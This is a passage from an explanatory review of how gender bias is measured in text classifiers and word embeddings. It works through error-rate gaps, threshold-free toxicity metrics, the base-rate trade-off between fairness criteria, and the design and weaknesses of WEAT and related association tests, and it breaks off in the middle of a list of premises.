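Newer proposals account for uncertainty when judging bias. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) scores a classifier by how many test cases are needed to detect the difference in error rates, with a smaller number meaning more bias. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, use the size of a gap, the width of its confidence interval and the number of positive cases in the group to decide whether to fix the model, collect more data, monitor it or do nothing. In their simulations, this lowered the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone,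 and it reduced both false alarms and missed bias.

### German job titles

Small samples also limit what we can learn about newer models. *Mind the Gap* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, 2025) tested five embedding models on occupation coding, the task of assigning people's descriptions of their work to official categories, of which Germany has 1,286. Most German job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "Autor" and "Autorin" for an author. For 39 such pairs from a telephone survey, each model listed the five categories whose embeddings were closest to each title.

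The two lists differed for 54% to 82% of the pairs, depending on the model and on which official descriptions it used. In one case the suggestions for "Autor" included composer and publishing manager, while those for "Autorin" included editor and notary.

The closest equivalent to a TPR gap here is the difference between feminine and masculine titles in how often the list contained the correct category. It was largest for an OpenAI model, at +18 points (72% for feminine titles and 54% for masculine ones). If the titles were independent samples, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to +39 points. Because the titles are paired, the real uncertainty could be smaller. But this was the largest of 35 gaps (five models with seven kinds of description each), and selecting the largest gap tends to exaggerate its size. The same model favoured feminine titles for five of the seven kinds of description,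 which makes pure chance less likely. Three other models had gaps below 10 points that changed direction depending on the kind of description, and Kononykhina and colleagues think these may be noise.

An IBM model was about equally accurate for the feminine and masculine forms of job titles in most settings, so its error-rate gap was near zero. Yet it gave different lists of suggestions for at least 64% of the pairs of titles. Two people with the same job could therefore see different suggestions because one wrote the feminine title and the other the masculine one.

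### One threshold among many

Suppose a toxicity filter gives four toxic comments about women scores of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and four toxic comments about men scores of 0.30, 0.45, 0.80 and 0.90. At a threshold of 0.50, the filter catches all four comments about women and two of those about men, a TPR gap of +0.50. At 0.75, it catches none of the comments about women and the same two about men, so the gap is −0.50. At 0.62, the gap is zero, so a vendor could make the filter look fair by choosing that threshold.

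*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* proposes five scores that don't depend on a threshold. Three of them use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. They differ in where the comments come from. With women as the group of interest, they are:

| Score | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | A low value suggests |
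|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About women | About women | Poor separation within the group |
| BPSN AUC | All others | About women | False positives for women |
| BNSP AUC | About women | All others | False negatives for women |

The other two scores are called average equality gaps. The positive gap equals 0.5 minus the probability that a random toxic comment from the rest of the data outscores a random toxic comment about women. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and a value above zero means toxic comments about women tend to score higher than other toxic comments. The negative gap makes the same comparison for harmless comments.

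The paper applied these scores to an early version of Perspective, a public toxicity filter, using template sentences. The BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, so harmless sentences containing that word got higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences without it more often than not. In a later version, it was 0.91. For "female" and "male", it was already 1.0 in the early version. These results are from 2019. The same filters showed more bias on real comments than on the templates.

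Threshold-free scores can also miss gaps. In the example with eight comments, a comment about men outscores one about women in exactly half of the 16 possible pairs, so the positive average equality gap is zero. Gaps of +0.50 and −0.50 at different thresholds cancel out. The paper acknowledges that all five scores can miss a case like this, in which one group's scores are more spread out than the other's.

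When a filter is in use, only the threshold it applies affects the people whose comments it screens, so the rate gaps at that threshold are still the right way to judge it. Threshold-free measures are more useful to a developer who hasn't chosen a threshold yet, or who supplies classifier scores to customers with different thresholds. A plot of the gap at every threshold would serve both purposes.

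### Why the rates can't all be equal

The conflict between equal precision and equal error rates comes from the base rate, p, which is the share of a group that truly belongs to the class. Out of N comments, a filter flags N × p × TPR toxic ones and N × (1 − p) × FPR harmless ones. The ratio of harmless to toxic comments among those flagged is also (1 − precision) / precision. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives the equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

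FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ, except in extreme cases such as a filter that never flags a harmless comment. In the invented example below, 20% of the comments about women and 10% of the comments about men are toxic.

| | About women | About men, with equal TPR and FPR | About men, with equal TPR and precision |
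|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless comments | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

When error rates are equal, more than half of the filter's flags on comments about men are false alarms, compared with a third of its flags on comments about women. To make precision equal, the filter has to flag fewer harmless comments about men. Harmless comments about women are then more than twice as likely to be removed as harmless comments about men.

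Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions on scores. Under the first, calibration within groups, 70% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7 belong to the class, and likewise for other scores. The second requires people who belong to the class to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who don't. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. They can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof applies to human judgments as well as algorithms.

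Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and TPR were equal for both groups, that difference alone would make the FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

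Those who want equal error rates argue that people who did not reoffend don't deserve a higher score because of their group. Those who want calibration or equal precision argue that a score must mean the same thing for everyone, since otherwise a judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently. Kleinberg and colleagues don't choose between them. For a toxicity filter that removes comments automatically, the case for equal error rates seems stronger, because the errors harm people who wrote harmless comments. If a moderator checks every flag, precision matters more.

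The conflict matters more when base rates differ more. In the real comments used in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, 13.68% of those mentioning women and 15.03% of those mentioning men were toxic. If TPR and precision were equal for both groups, the FPR for men would be only about 12% higher than for women. The conflict is much greater for occupations. About 85% of the surgeons in Bias in Bios are men, so the base rate of surgeons is roughly five times as high among men as among women.

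But this doesn't explain the negative TPR gap for surgeons. If precision and the FPR were equal for women and men, the formula would give women a higher TPR because their base rate is lower.

Whether a debiasing method appears to work can also depend on the measure. When Jourdan and colleagues gave everyone in the biographies the same first name and the same gendered words, the TPR gaps for surgeons and physicians shifted in women's favour, but the precision gaps shifted in men's favour. The models now assigned these two occupations to more women, so they correctly identified more female surgeons and physicians but also mislabelled more women who had other occupations.

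### When the labels are biased

The TPR and FPR compare a classifier's predictions with labels, so they can't reveal a bias that the classifier shares with the labels. Suppose there are 100 abusive posts about women and 100 about men, and annotators label 60 of the posts about women and 90 of those about men as abusive. A filter that reproduces these labels exactly has a TPR of 1 for both groups and a gap of zero. Measured against the actual abuse, its TPRs are 0.60 and 0.90, a gap of −0.30.

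Roy and colleagues describe 2019 research on the best-known case, a widely used health care algorithm that estimated how much care patients needed from how much their care had cost. Black patients had used less care, so they received lower scores than equally ill white patients, and this disparity did not show in the algorithm's overall performance figures. Occupational categories can have a similar flaw. According to Kononykhina and colleagues, earlier German classifications described men's work more accurately than women's, so even a program that applied them perfectly would have recorded women's jobs less accurately.

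Using several annotators for each text reduces random disagreement, but it doesn't help if the annotators share a prejudice. Template sentences that are obviously toxic or harmless avoid this problem, but they are much simpler than real comments. The labels in Bias in Bios come from the biographies themselves, so they depend less on annotators' stereotypes.

### Tiny false-positive rates

With many classes, FPR gaps are far smaller than TPR gaps. In the test sets of about 3,000 biographies that Jourdan and colleagues used for their smallest samples, the models labelled 41 people as surgeons, 30 of them correctly. The other 11 were false positives among about 2,900 people who were not surgeons, an FPR of about 0.4%. Even if all 11 were men, the FPR gap would be less than one percentage point. The TPR gap, which depends on only about 100 surgeons, could easily be 20 points.

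A small gap can be a threefold difference. For example, false positive rates of 0.2% for women and 0.6% for men differ by only 0.4 percentage points, but the rate for men is three times as high. The ratio of the two rates shows this, and so does the precision gap.

The equalized odds difference that Roy and colleagues use is the larger of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps, so it does not show the smaller one. This is reasonable for a yes/no prediction with balanced classes, but in a test with 28 occupations the larger gap will nearly always be the TPR gap.

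### What the averages hide

The TPR gap does not measure how good a classifier is. A classifier that recognised no surgeons at all would have a gap of zero, because its TPR would be zero for both women and men.

Debiasing can narrow the gap in true positive rate (TPR) while lowering the TPR for both women and men. In *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) applied four debiasing methods to Bias in Bios. One of them, which aims at equal opportunity, lowered the root mean square TPR gap from 15.7 to 12.0 points. But women's TPR fell from 80.6% to 73.4%, men's fell from 78.7% to 71.4%, and the gap grew in 39% of the occupations. A method that adds gender-swapped texts to the training data lowered the gap less, to 14.2 points, but changed the TPRs by less than 0.2 points.

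A classifier can also treat some women worse than others. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) studied whether occupation classifiers penalise people whose biographies depart from the gender norms of their occupation. They first trained a model to predict from scrubbed biographies whether a person's pronoun is "she" or "he", giving women and men equal weight within each occupation. The model's weights for 600 words correlated fairly well (0.68) with people's ratings of how feminine or masculine those words are.

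Next, for only the women in each occupation, they correlated the model's "she" score with a classifier's score for the correct occupation. A negative correlation means that the classifier gives higher scores to women whose biographies read more like men's. Finally, they correlated these results with the share of women in each occupation.

Using separate thresholds for women and men brought the TPR gap to zero, but the final correlation was still 0.80 for the bag-of-words classifier and 0.85 for averaged embeddings. Separate thresholds don't change the order of the women's scores. If the classifier ranks female surgeons with more typically feminine biographies below the others, a lower threshold for women correctly identifies more female surgeons, but it still misses those with the most feminine biographies first.

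Some "masculine" words, such as "computer" in a software engineer's biography, are legitimate evidence of an occupation. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with words that were not characteristic of the occupation. The correlations fell to 0.52 and 0.60. For BERT, the correlation fell from 0.46 to about zero, so the evidence of bias beyond job-related words is much weaker for that model.

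The final correlation shows whether the pattern follows the division of labour, and it can be high even if the effect within each occupation is small. Among female professors, the correlation between the "she" score and the occupation score was only 0.10 for bag of words and −0.02 for averaged embeddings. The bias towards gender norms and the TPR gap can move in opposite directions. Adversarial training, which penalises a classifier if a second model can predict gender from its output, gave the lowest final correlations for these two classifiers (0.41 and 0.55) but the largest TPR gaps.

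### People outside the two groups

All these gaps compare women with men, which leaves out people who are neither. Cheng and colleagues searched for biographies with pronouns such as "they" and "xe", and found more than 20 for only one occupation. That occupation was professor, with 21 biographies, compared with 10,677 for professors who use "she". With a TPR of 0.80, the 95% interval for a group of 21 would extend about 17 points either way, so a tester could detect only a very large gap. The German study is similarly limited because it did not test neutral job titles such as "Lehrkraft" (teacher).

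Often the tester doesn't know people's gender and has to infer it from names or photos. Mistakes in doing so distort the gap, especially when one group is small. If the tester mislabels the gender of 10% of each group in the earlier example of 40 female and 400 male surgeons, the group labelled "women" will contain 36 women and 40 men. If the classifier recognises 70% of the women and 80% of the men, and the labelling mistakes are random, the measured gap will be about −0.05 instead of −0.10.

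Mistakes in inferring gender may not be random, though, if the tester infers it from the same text that the classifier reads. Huang and colleagues avoided doing this. If the female surgeons mistaken for men are the ones the classifier most easily recognises as surgeons, the gap will look larger. Collecting more data reduces sampling error but not this kind of bias. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) proposes a limit on how large the bias can be in estimates based on each person's probability of belonging to a group. The limit depends on the tester's assumptions about what the inferred probabilities leave out.

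## How WEAT works and what its score can show

The Word Embedding Association Test copies the design of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological experiment that Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998 to detect associations people may not report when asked. Participants sort words as quickly as they can using two keys, each assigned to two categories. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other with unpleasant words. Another round swaps the pairings. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words, and psychologists infer that they associate the two. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the average response times (on a logarithmic scale) divided by their standard deviation. Greenwald and colleagues got a d of 1.35 from 32 participants, and anything above 0.8 conventionally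 counts as large.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced the participants with word embeddings and the response times with cosines. Their embeddings came from GloVe, a method that learns a static vector for each word from counts of the words around it. They downloaded 2.2 million vectors that GloVe's developers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. They also took their word lists from the psychological studies, which left them little room to pick words that would give a striking result.

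### From cosines to an effect size

WEAT needs four lists of words. Two of them, X and Y, contain the target words, for example male names and female names, and must be equally long. The other two, A and B, contain the attribute words, for example career words and family words. Each target word w first gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

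If "John" has an average cosine of 0.35 with the career words and 0.15 with the family words, its score is 0.20. The test statistic then compares the two target lists:

S = (sum of the scores in X) − (sum of the scores in Y)

The effect size uses means instead of sums and divides by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores of all target words:

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / SD of the scores in X and Y together

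Suppose two male names score 0.20 and 0.10 and two female names score −0.10 and −0.20. The means are 0.15 and −0.15, so the difference is 0.30. The overall mean is zero, so the SD is the square root of the mean squared score, √(0.10 / 4) = 0.158. Dividing the difference by the SD gives a d of about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2.

Dividing all four scores by 100 reduces the difference of means to 0.003 and the SD to 0.00158, so d is still 1.9. But each name is now almost equally close to the career and family words. A large d therefore shows that the two lists of names are well separated relative to the spread of their scores, but the associations themselves may be tiny. To show how strong they are, a tester also has to report the difference of means.

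The maximum of 2 applies when the SD is calculated by dividing by the number of items. Statisticians sometimes divide by one less than that number, and *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original WEAT code does this. That would lower d in the example to 1.64 and, with eight words in each target list, the highest possible value to 1.94. Two programs can thus produce slightly different effect sizes from the same vectors.

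WEAT uses a permutation test to check whether a result could be due to chance. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way and calculates S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a higher S than the real one. Four names allow six splits, and the real split in the example has the highest S, 0.60, so the published formula gives a p-value of zero. May and colleagues also count splits whose S equals that of the real one, which gives 1/6, or 0.17. Under their rule, four names cannot produce a significant result, however strong the association. Eight names of each gender allow 12,870 splits, which is enough for a significant result to be possible.

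Caliskan and colleagues approximated the p-value by drawing 100,000 random splits, fitting a normal curve to the results and measuring the area in its tail. With this method, p depends only on d and on the number of words in each target list, m, because it is the area of the normal curve beyond d × √(m/2) standard deviations. For one of their gender tests, with m = 8 and d = 1.06, this gives 2.12 standard deviations and a p-value of 0.017, close to the 0.018 they published. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a larger effect size does not guarantee greater significance. That is true when list lengths differ between tests, but when they are the same, the original method's p-value gives no information beyond d.

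The same formula shows that the usual labels for effect sizes don't apply to WEAT. If a tester splits sixteen words at random into two lists of eight, d will typically be about 0.5 or −0.5. Psychologists call 0.5 a medium effect, but in this test it is no more than chance would produce.

The p-value also means something different in WEAT than in the IAT. In an experiment with people, it shows whether the result could be due to which people took part, but the subjects of WEAT are words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, compares the vectors to an average over everyone who wrote the text, with no way to observe how the writers differ. A small p-value therefore can't show that embeddings trained on other texts would give the same result. To check this, the researchers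 repeated the tests with word2vec vectors trained on news and again found large and significant effects throughout.

### The three gender tests

Researchers still refer to the original tests by number, and three of them concern gender.

| Test | Target words | Attribute words | d for GloVe | p for GloVe | d for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT 6 | Male vs female names | Career vs family | 1.81 | 0.001 | 0.72 |
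| WEAT 7 | Maths vs arts | Male vs female | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
| WEAT 8 | Science vs arts | Male vs female | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.47 |

Every list has eight words. WEAT 6 compares male names such as John and Paul with female names such as Amy and Joan, using career words such as "salary" and "executive" and family words such as "wedding" and "cousins". The science words in WEAT 8 include "Einstein" and "NASA". A positive d means the pattern follows the stereotype, with male words closer to careers, maths and science.

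The last column comes from three IATs, two online with about 39,000 and 28,000 people and one in a laboratory with 91. Caliskan and colleagues say that the two kinds of d are not directly comparable, so the first row does not show that the embeddings are more than twice as biased as people. The IAT's d depends on how much response times vary, while WEAT's depends on how much the scores of sixteen words vary.

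The IAT is designed to isolate implicit associations, which people reveal under time pressure, but *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) points out that WEAT combines these with explicit bias. An essay arguing that women belong at home and a news report that mentions a woman's wedding can both move the vectors for female names towards family words. WEAT's score doesn't show which kind of text moved them, so it doesn't measure the writers' unconscious attitudes.

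In a separate analysis, Caliskan and colleagues calculated how much closer the vectors of 50 occupation words were to those of eight female words than to those of eight male words. They divided each occupation's difference by the standard deviation of its cosines with all sixteen words. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. They also tested 50 first names that both women and men have, such as Kelly and Tracy, and found a correlation of 0.84 with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

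The occupation result makes WEAT scores harder to interpret. If "nurse" is close to "she" partly because most nurses are women, the association reflects a fact about employment as well as, or instead of, a prejudice about who should be a nurse. "Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" calls such associations "veridical". WEAT has no term for the true share of women in a job, so it can't separate the two. An accurate association can still do harm if a classifier applies it to individuals, for example by overlooking a woman whose biography describes the operations she performs because most surgeons are men.

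### Sentences and contextual vectors

To test models that produce vectors for whole sentences, May and colleagues inserted the words into short templates, such as "This is ___." and "___ is here.", chosen to add as little meaning as possible. They then applied the WEAT formulas to the sentence vectors and called the method the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT).

They compared seven models that are now long out of date, from simple averages of GloVe vectors to BERT. On the career and family test, the positive values again mean that male names are closer to career words.

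| Model | d, names alone | d, names in templates |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| ELMo | −0.45 | −0.38 |
| GPT (2018) | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| BERT (large) | 0.21 | 0.08 |

None of the results for ELMo, GPT and BERT was significant. May and colleagues advise against concluding that these newer models had less gender bias. The models had learned from ordinary text, and nobody had tried to remove bias from them, so it was at least as likely that the test did not work on them.

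Their other results support this suspicion. The maths and science tests concern nearly the same stereotype and have lists of the same length, so they should give similar p-values. With averaged GloVe vectors in templates, both p-values were 0.00001, the smallest the program could report. But with BERT they were 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science, and with GPT they were 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science. Someone who ran only one test could have reported either strong bias or none for the same model, depending on which test it was.

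The surrounding sentence also affected the score. One test compared male and female names with words for competence and incompetence, such as "productive" and "ineffective". For BERT, d was −0.81 with the names alone, 0.39 in the neutral templates and 1.17 in the template "___ is an engineer". Only the last value was significant, and it did not remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

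May and colleagues suggest two explanations. The templates may carry more meaning than they appear to, or cosine may be a poor measure of similarity for these models. Either way, they conclude that SEAT, like WEAT, can detect bias but can't show that bias is absent.

Templates also affect significance, because each name appears in several sentences and the lists become longer. With longer lists, a smaller d is enough for a low p-value. For averaged GloVe vectors, d in the competence test fell from 1.62 for single words to 0.79 in templates, yet only the template result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The permutation test treats "This is Amy" and "Amy is here" as separate pieces of evidence, though both depend on the same name, so the p-values for sentences are probably too small.

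*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports a similar problem, finding that SEAT behaves erratically on BERT when the templates contain additional context. The paper also used SEAT to test a debiased BERT and found no significant bias on four of six test sets. Given SEAT's limits, this is weak evidence that the debiasing worked.

The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) uses real sentences instead of templates. For each word, it picks a sentence containing that word at random, takes the word's contextual vector from it and calculates d as WEAT does. It repeats this with new sentences until it has 10,000 effect sizes, then combines them in a weighted average that gives less weight to the more uncertain ones. This averaging method, called a random-effects model, allows the true effect to differ between samples.

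The spread of the 10,000 values can be as informative as their average. An average of 0.3 could mean that d is close to 0.3 in nearly all samples, or that it is 1.0 in half of them and −0.4 in the other half. In the second case, the model associates men with careers in some contexts and women with careers in others. CEAT replaces the dependence on templates with a dependence on the collection of sentences. Each of the 10,000 values is an ordinary WEAT effect size, so objections to d also apply to CEAT.

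### Frequent words and single-word lists

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) raises two such objections. The first concerns the length of vectors. In word2vec and GloVe, the dot product of two word vectors reflects how often the words occur together. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased between "he" and "she" if it has the same co-occurrence statistic with both. If the vectors reproduce the statistics of the text perfectly, an unbiased word has equal dot products with "he" and "she". But the cosine divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, which depend on how frequent the words are. So an unbiased word will have equal cosines with "he" and "she" only if those two words are equally frequent.

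An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect WEAT. Suppose the vector for "he" has length 3, the vector for "she" has length 2, and all other vectors have length 1. A family word has a dot product of 1.2 with both pronouns, because people of either gender often appear near it. Its cosines are 0.40 with "he" and 0.60 with "she", so its association score (male minus female) is −0.20. A maths word has a dot product of 0.12 with both pronouns, so its score is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. WEAT would score maths as more male than family, though neither word favours one gender. If the two words had the same dot product with the pronouns, the error would be the same for both and cancel out.

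Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is often small for gender, because "man" and "woman", or "boy" and "girl", are about equally common in most collections of text. They consider it more serious for lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words, which don't come in natural pairs.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, question whether length should count. They reply that some applications, such as grouping similar documents, use the cosine directly, and that it is unclear how much the information in a vector's length matters for fairness elsewhere. Dividing by length also gives each target word equal weight in an average. Whether length should count seems to depend on the system that uses the vectors. A program that compares documents by cosine ignores length, while a classifier that averages the raw vectors gives longer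 ones more influence.

The second objection is that d can reach its maximum even when the targets' scores barely differ. If each target list contains a single word, the SD of the two scores is exactly half the distance between them, so d is always 2 or −2 (or ±1.41 if the program uses the sample SD, which divides by n − 1). Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain" and found that "door" was the more male word when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but the more female word when they were "man" and "woman". The effect size was at its maximum both times, although the differences in cosine were only 0.021 and 0.071. For "dog" and "cat", a difference of 0.001 was enough to produce the maximum.

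They also report a p-value of zero for these results. But two words can be split only two ways, so if ties count, as they do in May and colleagues' version, p can never fall below 0.5. The apparent significance therefore comes from how the test treats ties. Caliskan and colleagues never used lists of fewer than six words, and they chose lists because many words have several meanings, which makes single-word comparisons unreliable. The objection still holds in part, because the test gave opposite results for "door" depending on whether it used "masculine" or "man". Longer lists average out such differences, though researchers still have to choose the words in them.

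As an alternative, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association, or RIPA. For a single gender pair, it is

RIPA(w) = w · (man − woman) / length of (man − woman)

The dot stands for the dot product. The formula measures how far the vector for w extends in the direction from "woman" to "man", without dividing by that vector's length. In the invented example, with "he" and "she" as the pair, the family word and the maths word would both have a RIPA of zero. With several pairs, the direction is the first principal component of their differences, which is the line along which those differences vary most.

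Under the same assumption of a perfect fit, RIPA for word2vec is proportional to log(p(w | man) / p(w | woman)), where p(w | man) is the probability of finding w near "man". A researcher can calculate the expected RIPA from the text and compare it with the actual RIPA in the vectors to see how much the embedding method has added. Ethayarajh and colleagues did so for word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. For 200 neutral words, the average strength of the gender association hardly changed (0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors). For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, such as "nurse", it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values mean female. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the stronger associations to indirect similarity, meaning that two words end up close together if they share many neighbours, even if they seldom occur near each other.

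RIPA has no significance test, because whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words occurred together in the text, and the vectors don't contain those counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues think WEAT's p-values are misleading for the same reason. RIPA is meant for static methods such as word2vec and GloVe, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect similar results from any gender pair as long as the difference between the two word vectors is roughly the same for every pair. That condition can fail in contextual models. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) examined 25 gender pairs in BERT and found that their directions had little in common and that the first principal component mostly followed two of them.

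### A score of zero

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT overstates bias. Schröder and colleagues show that WEAT can also miss bias. They say a bias score should be trustworthy, meaning that it is zero only if every target word is equally close to both genders, and comparable, meaning that its highest and lowest possible values are the same for every model.

WEAT's effect size, d, can be compared across tests with the same number of words because its limits are the same, but it isn't trustworthy. Suppose "engineer" and "lawyer" have association scores of 0.20 and 0.10 towards male words, and "secretary" and "nurse" also have 0.20 and 0.10. All four jobs lean male, but d is zero because the two lists have the same mean. The same happens if each list contains one job with a score of 0.20 and one with −0.20. The effect size measures only the stereotype the tester used to divide the words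 into two lists. If all target words have identical scores, d is undefined because the SD is zero.

The raw word score s(w, A, B) has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is trustworthy because it is zero exactly when a word is equally close to both attribute lists. But its maximum differs from model to model, because it equals the distance between the average male vector and the average female vector (after scaling each word's vector to length 1). This distance was 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa and 1.123 for the large version of BERT, so a score of 0.15 would be about three quarters of the maximum in the first model and about an eighth in the second.

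A higher d also doesn't always mean a stronger stereotype. If two stereotypically male jobs each score 0.10 and two stereotypically female jobs each score −0.10, d is 2. If one of the male jobs moves up to 0.50 and one of the female jobs down to −0.50, the difference of means triples, but d falls to 1.66 because the scores within each list are more spread out. With eight words in each list, a single extreme word could bring d down to about 0.5 even if the two lists' scores don't overlap. Schröder and colleagues found a milder case in DistilBERT, where a smaller selection of job titles gave a lower d than a larger one, even though its scores separated the stereotypically male and female jobs better.

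In a more dramatic example, their 2021 draft reports that replacing "sociologist" with the more stereotyped "nurse" lowered d in BERT from 1.73 to −0.09. The −0.09 can't be right, because the formula can't give a value below 1 when both words in one list score higher than both words in the other, as they do there.

The draft also proposes a score with both properties, called SAME. It divides each raw word score by its largest possible value, which puts it between −1 and 1 in any model, and then averages the absolute values so that opposite associations can't cancel out. The draft suggests also reporting the signed average, which shows whether the words as a group lean towards one gender, and the SD, which shows how much the words differ from each other. In the example of the four jobs that all lean male, the signed average would reveal the shared lean that d conceals.

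### Different words, different answers

Even with a flawless formula, a WEAT score would depend on its word lists. *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism* (2024) notes that because people choose these lists, a user can pick the terms that give the desired result. Choices made in good faith can also change the result. May and colleagues ran several tests both with first names and with group terms such as "woman" and "man", and the names produced significant results more often. A model could therefore seem more biased against women when the test uses names such as "Amy" and "Joan" than when it uses group terms. Caliskan and colleagues borrowed their lists from psychology, which prevents cherry-picking, but those lists were designed for American participants, and eight career words may not represent careers in general.

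*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the other choices matter in contextual models. The researchers divided occupations into stereotypically female and stereotypically male, and drew 20 random sets of ten from each group. Some sets should show more bias than others, and any two sound methods should rank the sets in largely the same order. The researchers therefore calculated each set's bias with different templates and checked whether the results were correlated.

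When the test used BERT's vector for the whole sentence, the correlations between results from supposedly neutral templates were weak and sometimes negative. For example, "There is the ___." and "The ___ is there." contain the same words, but their results had a slightly negative correlation. The results agreed better when the test used the vector of the inserted word instead. The template still had some influence, because BERT's vector for a word depends on the words around it.

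In a second experiment, Delobelle and colleagues measured how much information the templates contain. They had BERT predict the missing word in each template and compared the predictions with those for "This is the ___.", using a measure of difference that is zero for identical predictions. The other neutral templates scored between 0.56 and 2.57, and two templates that mentioned an engineer or a nurse scored 4.70 and 5.02. The neutral templates therefore contained less information than those two, but they were far from interchangeable.

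Different types of intrinsic measure also disagreed when Delobelle and colleagues applied them to five language models. The measures included variants of WEAT and others based on a model's predictions, for example those that compare the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. With only five models, a correlation must be close to 0.9 to be significant, so the individual figures are unreliable. The evidence of disagreement between templates is stronger because it rests on more data. Delobelle and colleagues recommend avoiding measures that work directly on embeddings, because their results also vary with the choice of vector, unlike those of prediction-based measures.

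### What WEAT was for

Many of these objections concern later uses of WEAT, such as ranking models by bias or checking whether a debiasing method worked. Caliskan and colleagues wanted to show that ordinary text contains the associations psychologists find in people, and that a program can learn them from word statistics alone. They proposed using WEAT to explore a suspected association before testing it on people, to compare groups that have written enough text, and to study populations that can no longer be tested. Sociologists have since applied the idea to books from every decade between 1800 and 2000, and found that stereotyped associations of gender with career, family, science and the arts have weakened but not disappeared.

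Several critics of WEAT accept it for this purpose. In their 2021 draft, Schröder and colleagues say it is still useful for proving that a bias is present, and in their later paper they consider it suitable for confirming biases but not for measuring their size. *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism* likewise finds it appropriate when researchers already know which bias they want to look for in a body of text. Ethayarajh and colleagues, however, reject WEAT altogether as a measure for word embeddings.

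The defence is convincing for the original result. If a researcher takes lists from an earlier study, finds a d of 1.81 and gets a similar result from a second set of embeddings, that is good evidence that the texts associate careers more with male names than with female names. The frequency problem could distort such a finding, but it is unlikely to have produced every stereotype that Caliskan and colleagues tested. Comparisons over time are less convincing if they rely on d, which can rise from one decade to the next simply because the scores within each list have become more alike.

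Embeddings are also an imperfect record of the text. Caliskan and colleagues chose them partly because they amplify patterns that are faint in the raw counts. This amplification helps detect an association, but the result for "nurse" suggests that it can make the association look several times stronger than it is in the text.

Caliskan and colleagues thought the associations could affect decisions, and gave résumé screening as a possible example. Their 2016 draft describes a deliberately simple program in which the associations would certainly affect the result. It judges whether a film review is favourable by adding up how much closer each word is to positive words than to negative ones. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, so replacing one with the other would change the score of an otherwise identical review. This program uses the associations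 directly as its decision rule, whereas the occupation classifiers in Bias in Bios learn their weights from labelled examples.

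## Why the two measures can give opposite verdicts

If a company finds a stereotype in its word vectors and no gap in its classifier's decisions, both results may be correct. People expect the two to agree because of an argument with four premises:

1. The words in the association test capture the associations that matter for the task.
2. Those associations reach the texts that the classifier reads.
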